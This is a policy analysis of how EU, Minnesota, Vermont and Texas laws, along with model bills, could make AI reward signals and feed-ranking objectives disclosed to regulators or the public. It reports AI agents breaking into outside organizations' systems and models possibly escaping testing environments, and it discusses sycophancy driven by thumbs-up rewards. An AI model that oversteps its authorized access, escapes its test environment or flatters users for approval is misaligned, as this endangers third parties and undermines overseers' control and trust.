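| Design of the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities | The reward signals and their weights |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities | Why the company chose those signals |
| How the company obtained and selected data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities | Who rated the answers, and how |
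| Data provenance | Tick boxes | Both, and companies building on the model | Whether the training data included user data |

The debt-advice company would therefore learn from the tick boxes whether the developer had trained on user data, but not what the data was for. It can ask for more information, and signatories promise to provide what such companies need to understand the model's limits, normally within 14 days, though signatories may protect their trade secrets.

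The form includes a sample answer of under 80 words for the training entry. It gives the exact objective for the first stage of training as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. For the second stage, it states only that the developer post-trained the model on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values and make it more useful. This identifies a data source and an intended result but omits the reward. A reader can't tell whether the preferences came from paid experts or from users pressing thumbs-up, or whether the reward included anything else.

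The sample is only an illustration, and the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could still find an equally thin entry inadequate. But a company that had copied the official example would have a good argument against a large fine.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta had refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had not adopted the documentation form. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission by other adequate means that they do.

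The Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Its signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, which includes how they intend the model to behave: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, what it should refuse and its system prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec is a document of this kind. A description of intended behaviour doesn't reveal the reward, and two companies could submit identical descriptions while giving users' approval very different weights in training. The description would still be useful to an official who also had the list of reward signals. If a company's principles called for candour but 40% of the model's reward came from predicted thumbs-up ratings, the official could ask whether that reward discouraged candour.

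### The public summary of training content

Article 53 requires companies to publish only one document about training, a summary of the content they used. This duty also applies to open-source models. The AI Office supplies the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training.

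In Section 2.4 of the template, the company answers two yes-or-no questions: whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions with the model, such as their prompts, and whether it used data from interactions with its other products. Ratings used to train a reward model could appear in any of three places, depending on who gave them.

| Who rates the answers | Section of the template | What the company publishes |
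|---|---|---|
| Users, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 2.4, user data | Yes or no, the type of data and any other products it came from |
| Another AI model | 2.5, synthetic data | Yes or no, the type of data and information about the model |
| Paid raters | 2.6, other sources | A short description |

A "yes" in Section 2.4 doesn't show what a model was rewarded for, because a company can train on user data in several ways. One company might use the text of conversations to improve its model's Danish. Another might take only the opening questions and have its own experts write good answers to them. A third might record which answers kept people talking and reward the model for producing more like them. All three would tick "yes", but only the third has made engagement an objective.

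A company that was already training on conversations would tick "yes" both before and after it added a thumbs-up signal to the reward. The template doesn't require the exact mix of data either, so a reader couldn't see that ratings had become more important.

Answering "no" to both questions would be more informative, because the company would be stating publicly that it hadn't trained the model on users' ratings or behaviour, and it could be fined if that were false. The company could still choose which version to release based on how many users came back, since the summary covers training data and not product metrics.

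The Commission deliberately left training methods out of the summary. The summary exists mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and the explanatory notice states that the template protects confidential information about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", a description that covers reward signals.

### If a company repeated the GPT-4o change

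OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs ratings to the reward, came before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. GPT-4o had been on the market since 2024, and Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market when the duties began into compliance. A company that made the same change to a newer model today would be a more useful example.

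Article 53 requires it to keep the documentation up to date. Under the Code, signatories must record relevant changes "in the information contained in the Model Documentation", including changes for new versions of the same model. Whether the company has anything to update therefore depends partly on what it wrote before. Suppose the entry read:

> We post-train the model with reinforcement learning, using human feedback and automated checks, so that its answers are helpful, accurate and safe.

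This would be true before and after the change, since thumbs ratings are human feedback. The company could leave the entry as it is, and an official who read it would learn nothing. A vague entry is therefore both easier to maintain and less revealing, as are a platform's vague terms and conditions under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act.

An entry that listed the signals would need a new item. One that gave their weights would show much more (the figures are invented):

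> On 24 April we added a prediction of users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward, with a weight of 20%. The main reward model's weight fell from 70% to 56%. We chose the new version because users preferred it in an A/B test.

That takes about 40 words, a tenth of the length the form recommends, so providers can't cite lack of space for leaving it out. The last sentence is the least certain to be required, because the form's "decision rationale" concerns design choices made in training, and choosing between finished versions comes later. Article 53 requires the results of the model's evaluation, which could include A/B tests, but it doesn't cover the targets of the team that ran them.

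The AI Office could argue that the vague entry was never adequate, because Annex XI sets a minimum. It could add that a company that changes what its training increases has changed what the model is designed to optimise for, however loosely it described this earlier. The company would reply that its objective was always helpfulness and that thumbs ratings were just another way to measure it. The Code's sample answer would partly support this reply. The AI Office's argument seems stronger where the company later concludes, as OpenAI did, that the new signal weakened the main one.

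Even the most detailed entry wouldn't have protected users from OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the company began and reversed it within a week and the AI Office sees the documentation only if it asks. The entry would be more useful to a later investigation. Signatories must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could compare the entries from before and after a change, even long after the company had replaced the model.

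### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Requests for information are the most useful of these powers for learning about rewards. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. An official who received the vague entry above could ask for every reward signal in a named release, the weight of each and the configuration file that contains them. The company might object that the AI Office doesn't need so much, but the AI Office couldn't check the entry without these records.

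The Commission can also evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the Act, either because the information it received is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* says evaluators may get the source code, the model's internal parameters and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts after checking their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

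Even with this access, tests of the finished model would measure sycophancy but not reveal its cause. To find the cause, evaluators would need the training code and configuration. The regulation's reference to source code may cover these, though a company could argue that they aren't part of the model. A request under Article 91 would avoid that dispute.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the duties, refuses access or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The penalty for incomplete information helps most when the AI Office asks specific questions. "With human feedback" might pass as a complete answer if the Office asked how a company post-trains its model, but an answer that left out thumbs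 ratings would be incomplete if it had asked for all reward signals.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, the requests show that the office expects companies to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may matter more for objectives than for most subjects, because outsiders cannot tell whether a vague entry about rewards conceals something the engineers who set the reward weights know.

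The publicly known requests concern other matters. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems, and considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both could expect EU investigations.

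The reward is not one of these topics, but an investigator might well ask about it. If an agent broke into a system to finish a task, it would be natural to ask whether its training had rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the method.

The incidents have also exposed a dispute about the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question as whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. A company might cite this exclusion to withhold its training records, because it does most of its post-training before release. That argument shouldn't work for a model it has since released, because Article 53 expressly requires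 documentation of the training and testing process. The argument would be stronger for models that never leave the laboratory, including rejected candidate versions, but weaker if the company had tried those versions on real users, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about things like computing power and evaluation results. Claims about rewards are at least as hard to check from outside.

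### Confidentiality and the Digital Omnibus

The public may never see what the AI Office learns about a model's reward. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A company's own archive is therefore likely to be the only lasting record of its models' rewards.

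As with the Commission's requests under the Digital Services Act, a company can't refuse to answer on grounds of trade secrecy, but secrecy limits what the Commission can do with the answer. If the Commission opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, the implementing regulation would generally prohibit it from disclosing business secrets. A published decision might therefore state that a company had described its objective misleadingly while redacting the real one. Users would still learn that the official account was wrong.

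The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and simplifies documentation for smaller companies. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every passage the Omnibus changed, none of them in Article 53. The duty to document a model's objective and the limits on who can read that documentation are therefore unchanged.

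### How the entry could become public

A company could publish its entry voluntarily. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing all or part of their documentation, but does not commit them to doing so.

The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII in light of technological developments, without new legislation from Parliament and the member states' governments. It could replace the loose wording of point 2(b) with a list of reward signals and their weights, which would give regulators better documentation. It could also add the objective to Annex XII, so that the debt-advice company would receive it. But it couldn't make the entry public this way, because Article 53 itself determines who receives the documents, and the annexes cover only their contents.

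The Commission could partly get round this by revising the template for the public summary. It could split the question about user data in two, asking whether the company trained the model on the text of users' conversations and whether it used their ratings or behaviour to reward the model. A "yes" to the second question would have alerted users to a change like the one in April 2025. Adding weights would be harder, because Article 53(1)(d) covers only a summary of the "content used for training", which doesn't include weights.

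Lawmakers would have to amend Article 53 to make the whole entry public. The simplest amendment would require the public summary in point 1(d) to describe what the model is designed to optimise for. Regulators could still receive the rest of the technical documentation, such as configuration files and test results, in confidence. Because the open-source exemption doesn't apply to point 1(d), the amendment would also cover developers of open-source models, who currently don't have to document their rewards for anyone. It wouldn't cover a start-up that post-trains an open model to prolong conversations unless lawmakers also lowered the threshold at which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

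## Minnesota and Vermont: state laws already passed on ranking systems

Minnesota and Vermont have passed laws that require companies to tell the public how heavily their ranking systems weight certain signals. In the EU, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act does not require this, and under the AI Act only regulators can read the documents that describe training objectives. Minnesota's law has applied to social media platforms since 1 July 2025 and also requires them to publish results of their experiments. Vermont's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers a wider range of online businesses that minors use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, is challenging the Minnesota law on free speech grounds under the First Amendment.

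### What Minnesota requires platforms to publish

Minnesota passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act in 2024. Its disclosure section, the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires platforms to post five kinds of information "publicly and conspicuously" on their websites. The most relevant to ranking is an explanation of how the platform assesses content quality and users' "expressed preferences", and how it weights those assessments "in relation to other signals".

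Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions*, an expressed preference must be freely given, considered, specific and unambiguous. A platform can't infer one from the time a user spends on something or from comments and reshares. Pressing "not interested" on a video should therefore count, but watching it to the end doesn't. Likes are harder to classify because the definition doesn't mention them.

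Suppose a video site states that quality makes up 20% of a video's score, expressed preferences 10% and other signals 70%. Readers would learn that what users ask for counts much less than the other signals, but not whether those signals were watch time, likes or something else, because the law doesn't require the site to break down the 70%. The law doesn't clearly require percentages either, so a site might try to comply with a phrase like "moderate weight". A site that assessed neither quality nor preferences would have to say so.

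Platforms must also publish statistics on time spent and on each type of interaction, such as liking, commenting and posting. The statistics must show eight points in the distribution, from the 10th percentile of account holders to the 99.9th. These can reveal a small group of very heavy users that an average could hide. For example, they might show that the median account holder spends 20 minutes a day on a platform while the 99th percentile is seven hours (both figures invented). They wouldn't show whether the platform had aimed for such heavy use.

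The remaining statistics concern notifications, including how many a platform sends in each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. A platform must also explain how it limits excessive activity, for example by capping how many messages an account can send per hour.

In 2026, the Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to civil law; establishing requirements for social media platforms* amended the disclosure section. Its only addition to that section is that, from July 2027, platforms must explain how they estimate their account holders' ages. The act also prohibits larger platforms from showing children under 16 a feed based on their personal information, but this prohibition doesn't require platforms to explain how the feed works.

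### Minnesota's experiments clause

The most unusual duty is to describe every product experiment run on 1,000 or more users. Under the Digital Services Act, only regulators and approved researchers can ask for this kind of material. Minnesota defines a "user" as an account holder located in the state, but the threshold is still low for a large platform. If three million Minnesotans had accounts, a test on 0.1% of them would involve 3,000 people.

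For each experiment, the platform must describe the conditions it compared and report how they affected how much users viewed or engaged with three kinds of content: content they had called high or low quality, content that did or didn't match their expressed preferences, and content that broke the platform's rules. In the following invented example, a video site tests giving more weight to predicted watch time.

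| Daily result per user | Old weights | Heavier weight on watch time | Must the site publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of videos that users call low quality | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Views of videos on topics the user asked to see less of | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Views of videos that break the site's rules | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Minutes on the site | 48 | 52 | Apparently not |
| Share of users who return the next day | 61% | 63% | Apparently not |

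The public would learn that the site had tried giving watch time more weight, and that people then watched more of what they consider bad. That is much more than they would learn under Article 27. But the clause doesn't require the site to disclose the last two rows, which may show why it ran the test, or to say which version it kept. Readers could only guess at the objective from the experiments the site chose to run.

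The clause also inadvertently gives companies a reason to drop the surveys that could help them rank by something better than watch time. A site knows which videos users consider low quality only if it asks them or gives them a button to press, and a site that stopped asking would have no results to report in the first row.

The disclosure section doesn't provide for independent audits or set a timetable for updates. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, enforces it under a broad provision that doesn't specify what actions he can take, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). A false claim about weights could therefore go uncorrected for years unless his office investigated or an employee reported it.

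### Vermont's purpose, inputs and weights

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025), also called Act 63, comes closer to requiring companies to disclose an objective. A covered business must prominently and clearly state "the purpose of each algorithmic recommendation system" on its website or app. It must also list the inputs to the system and explain, for each one:

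- how the business measures or determines it
- how it uses the personal data of minors
- how it influences the recommendations
- how much it weighs relative to the other inputs.

Unlike Article 27, the act requires the relative weights themselves, and its text isn't limited to the most important inputs.

Whether a company must reveal its objective depends on the word "purpose", which the act doesn't define. A video site could write "to help you find videos you'll enjoy" or "to increase the time you spend watching". Both describe a purpose, but the second is more useful. The state's attorney general can make rules under the act and could specify that a purpose includes any measure the company built the system to increase. Without such a rule, most companies will probably choose wording like the first.

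The meaning of "inputs" is nearly as uncertain. For X, it could mean the past behaviour that the ranking model takes in or the predictions that the scoring formula weights. If it means the predictions, X would have to publish something very like the configuration file it released in August 2026. If it means past behaviour, there is no fixed weight to publish, because a machine-learning model gives the same click a different influence for different users and posts. A company could then describe watch history as "very important" and leave out the weights on its predictions. Reading "inputs" as the predictions fits the act better, because the act requires companies to state relative weights and past behaviour has no fixed ones.

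The act covers a business that operates in Vermont, earns most of its revenue from online services, controls how it processes personal data and offers something minors are reasonably likely to use. A business meets the last condition if, for example, at least 2% of its audience is aged 2 to 17. These criteria cover much more than social media, although the act exempts some organizations, including news publishers whose staff are mostly journalists.

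Although the act focuses on minors, its duty to explain recommendation systems covers every such system a business uses, including those for adults. The adult coverage matters because the act also prohibits businesses from using known minors' personal data to recommend media, except for data such as an explicit request for cat videos, a privacy setting or a search query. A compliant feed for a 14-year-old would therefore have few behavioural inputs to disclose, while the adult feed on the same app could have hundreds.

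A business that breaks these rules commits an unfair and deceptive act under Vermont's consumer protection law, and the attorney general can investigate and sue. The rules don't require businesses to disclose experiment results. The Better Feeds bills would require companies to disclose their product teams' targets, which neither state requires.

### Whether the statutes reach chatbots

Minnesota's law doesn't cover a standalone chatbot. It defines a social media platform as a service that lets account holders create, share and view user-generated content for a substantial purpose of social interaction, sharing such content or personal networking. People who ask ChatGPT for advice aren't doing any of these. The definition also excludes internet search providers, so classifying ChatGPT as a search engine, as the European Commission does, wouldn't bring it under Minnesota's law.

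A chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X, is different because X is plainly a social media platform. The duty to explain ranking weights still wouldn't help much, because an "algorithmic ranking system" determines the selection, order or prominence of content "from a set of information", whereas Grok composes its answers. But the experiments clause covers "all product experiments", not just those involving ranking systems, and the law defines content to include any media a user reads or interacts with on the platform, whoever or whatever produced it.

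Suppose X gave 5,000 Minnesotans one version of Grok and another 5,000 a version trained with a heavier reward for thumbs-up ratings. On this reading, X would have to publish how much people engaged with answers they had rated as good or bad, and describe the experimental conditions. If the two versions differed only in their training reward, an honest description would have to mention the reward. X would presumably write only "version A and version B", and the attorney general would have to argue that those labels don't describe the conditions.

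This is the closest either statute comes to requiring public disclosure of a chatbot's reward, but it depends on an untested reading of "product experiment", which is undefined. The disclosure would also leave out any signal that X used in every version it tested, and the published results could look reassuring, as OpenAI's A/B tests did in April 2025.

Vermont's law can cover the company behind a standalone chatbot. OpenAI, for example, presumably earns most of its revenue online, and at least 2% of ChatGPT's users are probably minors. But the duty to explain recommendation systems fits chatbots poorly, because it applies to systems that "select, filter, and arrange media" on the company's website, and composing an answer doesn't involve arranging existing media.

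The act's separate duty to describe features has no such limit. For every feature that uses known minors' personal data, a business must describe the feature's purpose, what data it collects and uses, how it uses the data, who else receives the data and how long the business keeps it. A chat function is a feature, and a 15-year-old's conversations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are personal data if the company can link them to an account.

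If OpenAI trained a reward model on those ratings, it should have to say so when describing how the feature uses the data. That seems true even though OpenAI could argue that the company does the training, not the chat feature, because the law is meant to tell families what happens to children's data. But "we use ratings to improve our models" would probably be enough. Vermont requires relative weights for the inputs of recommendation systems but not for the data that features use, so OpenAI would not have to disclose how much of the reward came from thumbs ratings.

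Another part of the act may make even this disclosure rare. A business may not collect or keep a known minor's personal data unless the data is necessary to provide the service the minor is actively using, and it may not reuse the data for a new purpose. A chatbot doesn't need to keep a teenager's thumbs-up to answer a homework question, so the safest course for a company is to exclude known minors' ratings from training. The company would then have no such use to describe, although the teenager would still be talking to a model shaped by adults' ratings.

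The attorney general could learn more in an investigation. The act requires businesses that process minors' data to design their services so they don't cause reasonably foreseeable compulsive use, which it defines as repetitive use that materially disrupts activities such as a minor's sleep, eating or learning. An investigator looking into a chatbot that kept teenagers up at night would have good reason to ask whether its training had rewarded longer conversations. The company would give its answer to the attorney general's office rather than post it on its website.

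### NetChoice's suit against Minnesota

NetChoice sued on 30 June 2025, the day before the Minnesota law took effect. The case (0:25-cv-02741) is before Judge Nancy E. Brasel in the federal district court for Minnesota, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025). NetChoice mainly argues that ranking algorithms are editorial judgments. In the complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*, it compares the law to making a newspaper reveal its editorial decision-making process. NetChoice adds that First Amendment protection applies even when a platform programs an algorithm to urge people to stay on its product.

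That is a bold claim, since it would protect an engagement objective as fully as a newspaper's view of what belongs on the front page. The newspaper comparison fits other parts of the law better. Most people would be alarmed by a rule that made a newspaper explain how it judges the quality of articles, and Minnesota requires almost the same explanation from platforms.

NetChoice (2025) also makes several arguments that don't depend on whether ranking is speech:

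- The law takes companies' trade secrets without compensation.
- It demands data from around the world, not just Minnesota, and so burdens interstate and international commerce.
- Its undefined terms are too vague to follow and invite unequal enforcement.

The objection to worldwide data has some basis in the law's text. The usage percentiles cover "all platform account holders", and the law limits its definition of a user to Minnesota, but not its definition of an account holder. The legislature could fix this by changing a word or two. The vagueness objection is harder to dismiss. MediaPost reports that NetChoice singles out the phrase "the quality of content", and Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics and law at the University of Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that vagueness challenges to laws affecting speech have succeeded before.

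NetChoice objects to the publication itself and also calls the law a backdoor, through which Minnesota would use the disclosures to pressure platforms into changing what they show. Paul Taske, one of its lawyers, told the Star Tribune that the government can't do indirectly what it can't do directly. The worry is plausible, because an attorney general who read that a platform gave little weight to quality could threaten to investigate it. But almost any disclosure law exposes a company to pressure from people who dislike what the company discloses, and that pressure is often part of the law's purpose.

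Ellison replied publicly that companies had tested "powerful and addictive new algorithms and features on Minnesotans effectively in secret", without oversight by parents or the public. This defends the experiments clause fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of the duty to explain quality, which has little to do with secret testing.

The judge had not ruled as of 29 April 2026, according to MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota's social media health warning law* (2026). NetChoice's page on the case lists no filing after the complaint.

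That same day, NetChoice brought a separate case against Minnesota, number 0:26-cv-02405, over a law that makes platforms show users mental health warnings. The two cases are easy to confuse because NetChoice is the plaintiff, Ellison is a defendant and Brasel is the judge in both. The state has asked the court to dismiss the case, and its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) compares social media companies to tobacco companies that denied the risks of smoking. NetChoice (2026) opposed the motion in July. A ruling there could suggest how Brasel thinks about compelled speech, but it wouldn't settle the disclosure case, because the warnings present the state's view of social media, while the disclosure law requires companies to provide facts about their own systems.

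### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply this limit more or less strictly depending on the kind of speech, and three decisions matter most for ranking disclosures.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The advertisement didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Governments usually win under this test.

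*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large platforms report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports weren't commercial speech, because they would reveal a company's opinions on contested subjects. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. California lost under this test, as governments usually do.

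In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and orders posts according to its own standards. It expressly did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. It also told the lower courts to ask whether requiring platforms to explain moderation decisions to individual users unduly burdens expression, citing *Zauderer*.

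The dispute over the Minnesota law is therefore largely about which of the first two decisions its disclosures resemble, and the answer could differ for each disclosure duty.

| Duty | Minnesota's best argument | NetChoice's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and notification statistics | They are plain numbers about a service | Collecting them worldwide is unduly burdensome |
| Weights on quality and preferences | They are facts about how a product works | They reveal editorial priorities |
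| How a platform assesses quality | Users should know what a feed promotes | This asks for opinions, as California's law did |
| Experiment results | Users took part without knowing it | Publishing so many tests is costly and exposes trade secrets |

The statistics look safest, because a count of notifications sent at 2 a.m. contains no opinion. The duty to explain quality looks most vulnerable to challenge. A platform's definition of quality may include its views on misinformation or offensive posts, which would make the explanation similar to the reports in *X Corp.* Minnesota can answer that its law lists no controversial categories and lets each platform decide what quality means. The Ninth Circuit's decision also doesn't bind courts in Minnesota, which is in the Eighth Circuit.

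The ruling on weights is the hardest to predict. A weight of 0.5 for a like is as factual as a price, but it could also reflect editorial judgment, since a newspaper's rule for choosing its front page could be written as a number too. Minnesota has a further difficulty because *Zauderer* concerned misleading advertising, while Ellison's complaint is about secrecy. Several appeals courts have accepted other reasons for requiring factual disclosures, such as informing consumers about a product. Minnesota would need Brasel to do the same or to find that platforms' current explanations mislead people.

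The question that *Moody* left open may matter more than either comparison. If a feed only shows what it predicts will hold a user's attention, it is difficult to say what opinion it expresses. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds because NetChoice hadn't shown how they burdened each covered company's expression. But according to NetChoice, a Florida court took a broader view in 2026, holding that "mixed curation", which combines editorial standards with algorithmic ranking, is protected.

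A platform that wants its ranking weights treated as editorial judgment may therefore have to prove that it ranks posts by its own standards. The natural evidence is the weights and objectives it wants to keep private, though it could ask the judge to seal them. Even under seal, evidence that nine tenths of a post's score came from predicted watch time would be awkward for a company that insists its feed reflects editorial values.

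Vermont's law avoids some of these problems. It requires companies to disclose purposes, inputs and weights without mentioning quality, so they would have less reason to call it a demand for their opinions. They could still object to publishing weights and revealing trade secrets. Courts have been much less willing to accept laws that make platforms repeat a state's contested claims. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors about the health effects of using them (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). Neither Minnesota's disclosure section nor Vermont's requires a company to say that its feed is harmful.

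### The Texas law and the Fifth Circuit

Texas has required a much more limited disclosure since September 2024. The Texas Legislature's *Use of Digital Services by Minors* (2023), part of HB 18, applies to social media services that use algorithms to suggest, promote or rank information for users they know to be minors. These services must publish an overview of how they use the algorithms, how the algorithms rank or filter information, and which personal information they use as inputs. The overview doesn't have to include a purpose or any weights, and this part of the law explicitly doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets. The law doesn't cover standalone chatbots because they don't connect users with one another.

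HB 18 also requires platforms to have a strategy for keeping harmful material from minors, which must include giving independent security researchers access to their algorithm code. The same trade-secret exemption applies, and ranking code is among the things companies most readily call a trade secret, so this access may add less to the overview than it appears to.

On 24 July 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled on a challenge to HB 18 by NetChoice and others. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas (2026) wrote for the majority that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides the duty to monitor and filter harmful content. Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. The majority held that Section 230 also overrides a clause that requires platforms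 to keep their algorithms from interfering with the filtering. It didn't rule on the First Amendment or on the neighbouring clause, which contains the duty to publish an overview.

The panel asked whether a duty would necessarily require a company to monitor, alter or remove other people's content. Describing a ranking system requires none of these, so under that test Section 230 probably would not have blocked the overview. The same reasoning would help Minnesota and Vermont if a company invoked Section 230 against their laws.

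The ruling no longer counts as precedent, however, because an order of 28 October in the Fifth Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) vacated the panel's opinion. All the court's active judges who aren't disqualified will rehear the case. The duty to publish an overview was never blocked, because the trial court refused to suspend all of HB 18 and stopped only specific parts. Those parts include the filtering strategy, which covers access to code.

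The rehearing could still affect ranking disclosures, depending on how the court applies *Moody*. Judge James Ho, who dissented from the panel's ruling on filtering, argued that a platform's choice and arrangement of posts is its own speech, so Section 230 doesn't protect it. If the full court agreed, platforms would lose a defence against laws that regulate their feeds. But in Minnesota, NetChoice could cite the decision as further support for its claim that ranking is speech.

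## The Better Feeds bills: disclosing weights and product-team targets

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill of November 2025, a draft that legislators can copy in whole or in part, would require companies to publish the targets they set for the teams that build their feeds. Neither Minnesota nor Vermont requires this. Lawmakers in Alabama, Illinois and Minnesota introduced versions of the bill in early 2026, but none became law. A bill in Congress, H.R. 6253, is more direct and would make platforms tell minors what quantities their feeds are "designed to optimize".

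### What the model bill requires

The model bill covers any website or app that does business in the state and uses personal data to rank items for its users. This includes online shops, streaming services and search engines as well as social media, and the bill sets no minimum size. A site or app is exempt only if it personalizes with nothing more than users' own settings, technical information about their devices, or search queries that it doesn't store with their identities.

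A covered platform would have to post a list of its recommender systems, a description of each input and its source, and the weights. It would sort the weights into four groups by their "relative importance in contributing to the system's output". The state's attorney general would write more detailed rules.

A platform could do this sorting in two ways that give very different results. The table applies both methods to eight of the weights X published in August 2026, using invented average probabilities. Group 1 is the most important.

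| Signal | Weight | Average probability | Average points | Group by size of weight | Group by average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 1 | 3 |
| Mute | −58.8 | 0.001% | −0.0006 | 1 | 4 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.01% | −0.0043 | 2 | 3 |
| Block | −31.2 | 0.001% | −0.0003 | 2 | 4 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.0100 | 3 | 2 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.0200 | 3 | 1 |
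| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0050 | 4 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.0250 | 4 | 1 |

Likes are in the bottom group when signals are sorted by the size of their weights, but in the top group when they are sorted by average points. The bill refers to contribution, which favours average points, but the attorney general's rules would need to make this clear. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) argues that such disclosures would let the public see whether platforms rely most heavily on clicks, likes and shares. Sorting by the size of the weight would obscure that here, because reports and mutes would come first.

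Either way, the groups conceal a lot. X could multiply the weight on likes by eight, from 0.5 to 4, and every signal would stay in the same group. This lack of detail also makes the groups less useful to spammers and competitors, which may be the reason for using them.

### Why the bill covers team targets

A platform would also have to publish each year the "high-level objectives, key results, and performance metrics" by which it evaluates the product teams that design its recommender systems. Many companies manage teams with objectives, which are goals stated in words, and key results, which are measurable targets. A video site might give its feed team the objective "make the feed more rewarding" and the key result "raise daily viewing from 48 to 52 minutes per user". The public could learn from the key result that the site wanted its team to increase viewing time, which is not clear from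 the objective alone.

*Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, an earlier Knight-Georgetown Institute toolkit of separate clauses, gives the fullest version of the reasoning in a note. A platform may track hundreds or thousands of metrics, covering engagement, revenue, advertising and quality. If it published them all, readers would have "a sea of information" and no way to tell which metrics take priority when they conflict. The metrics a company uses to judge its teams are a better guide to what it considers most important.

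The institute also expects companies to change their targets if they have to publish them, because a company would rather announce that it rewards teams for satisfying users than for keeping them up late. It would be alarmed if a company's team metrics consistently measured only engagement, and not user value, satisfaction or harm prevention.

The first argument is convincing, but the second depends on companies not moving their engagement targets elsewhere. A site could judge its feed team by survey results and its executives by viewing time, and the executives could then approve only changes that increased viewing. The clause also doesn't clearly require a company to say how much each target counts. If a team had six targets but only one affected bonuses, a list without weights would be misleading.

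The bill requires independent audits only for its long-term comparisons, so no auditor would check the published targets. However, publishing a false list of targets would be risky because everyone on the product team would know it was false, whereas far fewer people are likely to know the exact value of a ranking weight.

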